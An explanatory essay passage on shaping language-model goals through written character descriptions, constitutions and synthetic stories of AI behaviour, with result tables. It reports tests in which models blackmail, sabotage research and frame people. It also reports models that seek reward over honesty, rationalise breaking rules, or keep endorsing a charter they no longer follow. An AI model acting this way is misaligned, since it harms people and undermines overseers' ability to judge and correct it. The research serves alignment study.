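Because language models learn from human writing, developers can also describe what they want in ordinary language. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Early writers on AI goals had to ask how a programmer could define a rule such as "don't deceive". A language model already represents much of what people mean by honesty, so a developer can describe an honest character without defining deception in code.

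Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a document called a constitution. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of teaching this character to Claude Sonnet 4. They measured each version's average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
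| Examples of good conduct in scenarios similar to the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more explanation of ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice is the most informative entry because the user faces the dilemma in those examples and the Assistant only discusses it, so the model couldn't simply have memorised what to do in the tests. The model trained on the advice also scored better on a broader assessment than the models trained on imitations of the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

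Descriptions can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different written specifications, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could learn different values from the same examples. This addresses the CoinRun problem, in which the same rewards fitted two goals, because a description can indicate which goal the examples are meant to teach.

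Describing a character is much easier than writing a utility function, but it gives developers less precise control. A word such as "caring" has many associations, and developers may not want all of them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science".

### Stories about well-behaved AI

If models learn from stories how an AI behaves, developers could change the stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's.

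They then asked each network what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with one good and one bad option. The invented documents covered situations from the first group of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Chose the bad action, situations in the documents | Chose the bad action, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
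| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are evidence that models can learn unwanted behaviour from human writing about AI. The last row shows that other writing can more than offset this effect. The network trained on the good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text, when both had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

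But choosing between two written answers is very different from acting well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, adding them at the end of pre-training and then training the model to reason about mathematics and code. Good stories still gave better results than bad ones on the multiple-choice questions. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither set made a clear difference on average. In conversation, good and bad stories mostly helped about equally, perhaps because both drew the model's attention to questions of AI safety.

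OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the results don't rule out that the documents help when combined with safety training. Anthropic got better results by combining stories with documents about its constitution, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment.

When a network learns about a character may also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections by a well-behaved AI to about 10 per cent of the documents that a network learned from. After a harmful passage, for instance, the AI might comment on it in light of its principles. Networks trained on these reflections throughout pre-training made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than one trained on them only at the end. The advantage was about 4 percentage points in a smaller network and 19 in a larger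 one. It also depended on post-training that matched the character. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from good stories by adding them only in the last tenth of training. The two studies used different texts and tests, so the best time to teach a character remains unclear.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how easily later training can undo this work. They trained a model on documents about a charter of fair principles for assigning ships to trade routes, then on 8,192 practice decisions in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the practice decisions (2 per cent) clearly favouring profit, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.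 It still discussed and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who judged its goals by talking to it would have seen almost no change.

### When rewards compete with the character

Developers have been using much more reinforcement learning, especially for mathematics, programming and other work that software can score. Imitating a person is only one way to score well. For example, networks that began with random settings reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing only against themselves.

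A model might also learn to aim for whatever its grader, the software that scores its work, seems to reward. This is hard to detect, because the model will behave just like one that aims for what its developers want as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

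They did this with versions of o3 from different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what it believed would score well. It also sided with the grader more often across 14 coding tests, although the trend was stronger in some than in others. Safety training might have reduced the effect, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

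Humans can be reward-seeking too. A student who cares only about marks will write whatever the examiner seems to want. But reward-seeking is still a problem for goal specification, because if a model behaves well because it expects good behaviour to score well, its behaviour during testing is a poor guide to what it will do when nobody is scoring it.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the character in the shipping experiment. After training on examples to imitate, a model that had seen the charter documents had a 34 per cent advantage in following the charter over one that hadn't. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 per cent. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter but then chose profit.

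A direct conflict between rewards and character is harder still to handle. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a model to follow a constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The model still learned to break them, often reasoning that they didn't cover the case. It kept some good behaviour in tasks unlike the ones that rewarded rule-breaking. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that conflicting rewards may have contributed to incidents in 2026 in which models broke rules they knew.

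Other findings suggest that a character can last through further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their documents persisted through reinforcement learning designed to make Claude harmless. Marks and colleagues report an impression, not a measurement, that personas did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They expect that personas could become a less useful guide if training moves further from conversation, for example to running machinery in hundreds of factories.

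The type of reward probably explains much of the disagreement. Anthropic's harmlessness training rewarded the character it had taught, while Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the opposite. But a conflict between reward and character can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's training in mathematics and code didn't reward bad conduct, and the effect of the good stories still failed to carry over to realistic tasks.

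### Holding the architecture fixed

Tice and colleagues gave their four networks the same architecture and varied only the training text. The networks made bad choices between 9 and 51 per cent of the time, depending on the text. Human writing can therefore make an AI's motives better or worse without any change to its cognitive architecture.

This weakens one reason for preferring a nonhuman design. Yudkowsky expected an AI built from scratch to have no selfishness to suppress, because evolution hadn't shaped it. That may be true of a machine that learns nothing from people, but a language model can pick up selfish behaviour from stories, even though it has no evolved instincts and only partly resembles the brain, as with the workspace found in Claude.

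Developers can already express a goal to a language model as a description of a character, even though nobody modelled its network on the brain. This weakens one reason for preferring a humanlike design.

But these experiments can't show whether a humanlike architecture would itself make goals harder to specify. To find out, researchers would have to give the same training to a brain-like system and an ordinary network of similar ability, then compare how often each pursued goals its designers didn't intend. Nobody has built a brain-like system capable enough for that comparison.
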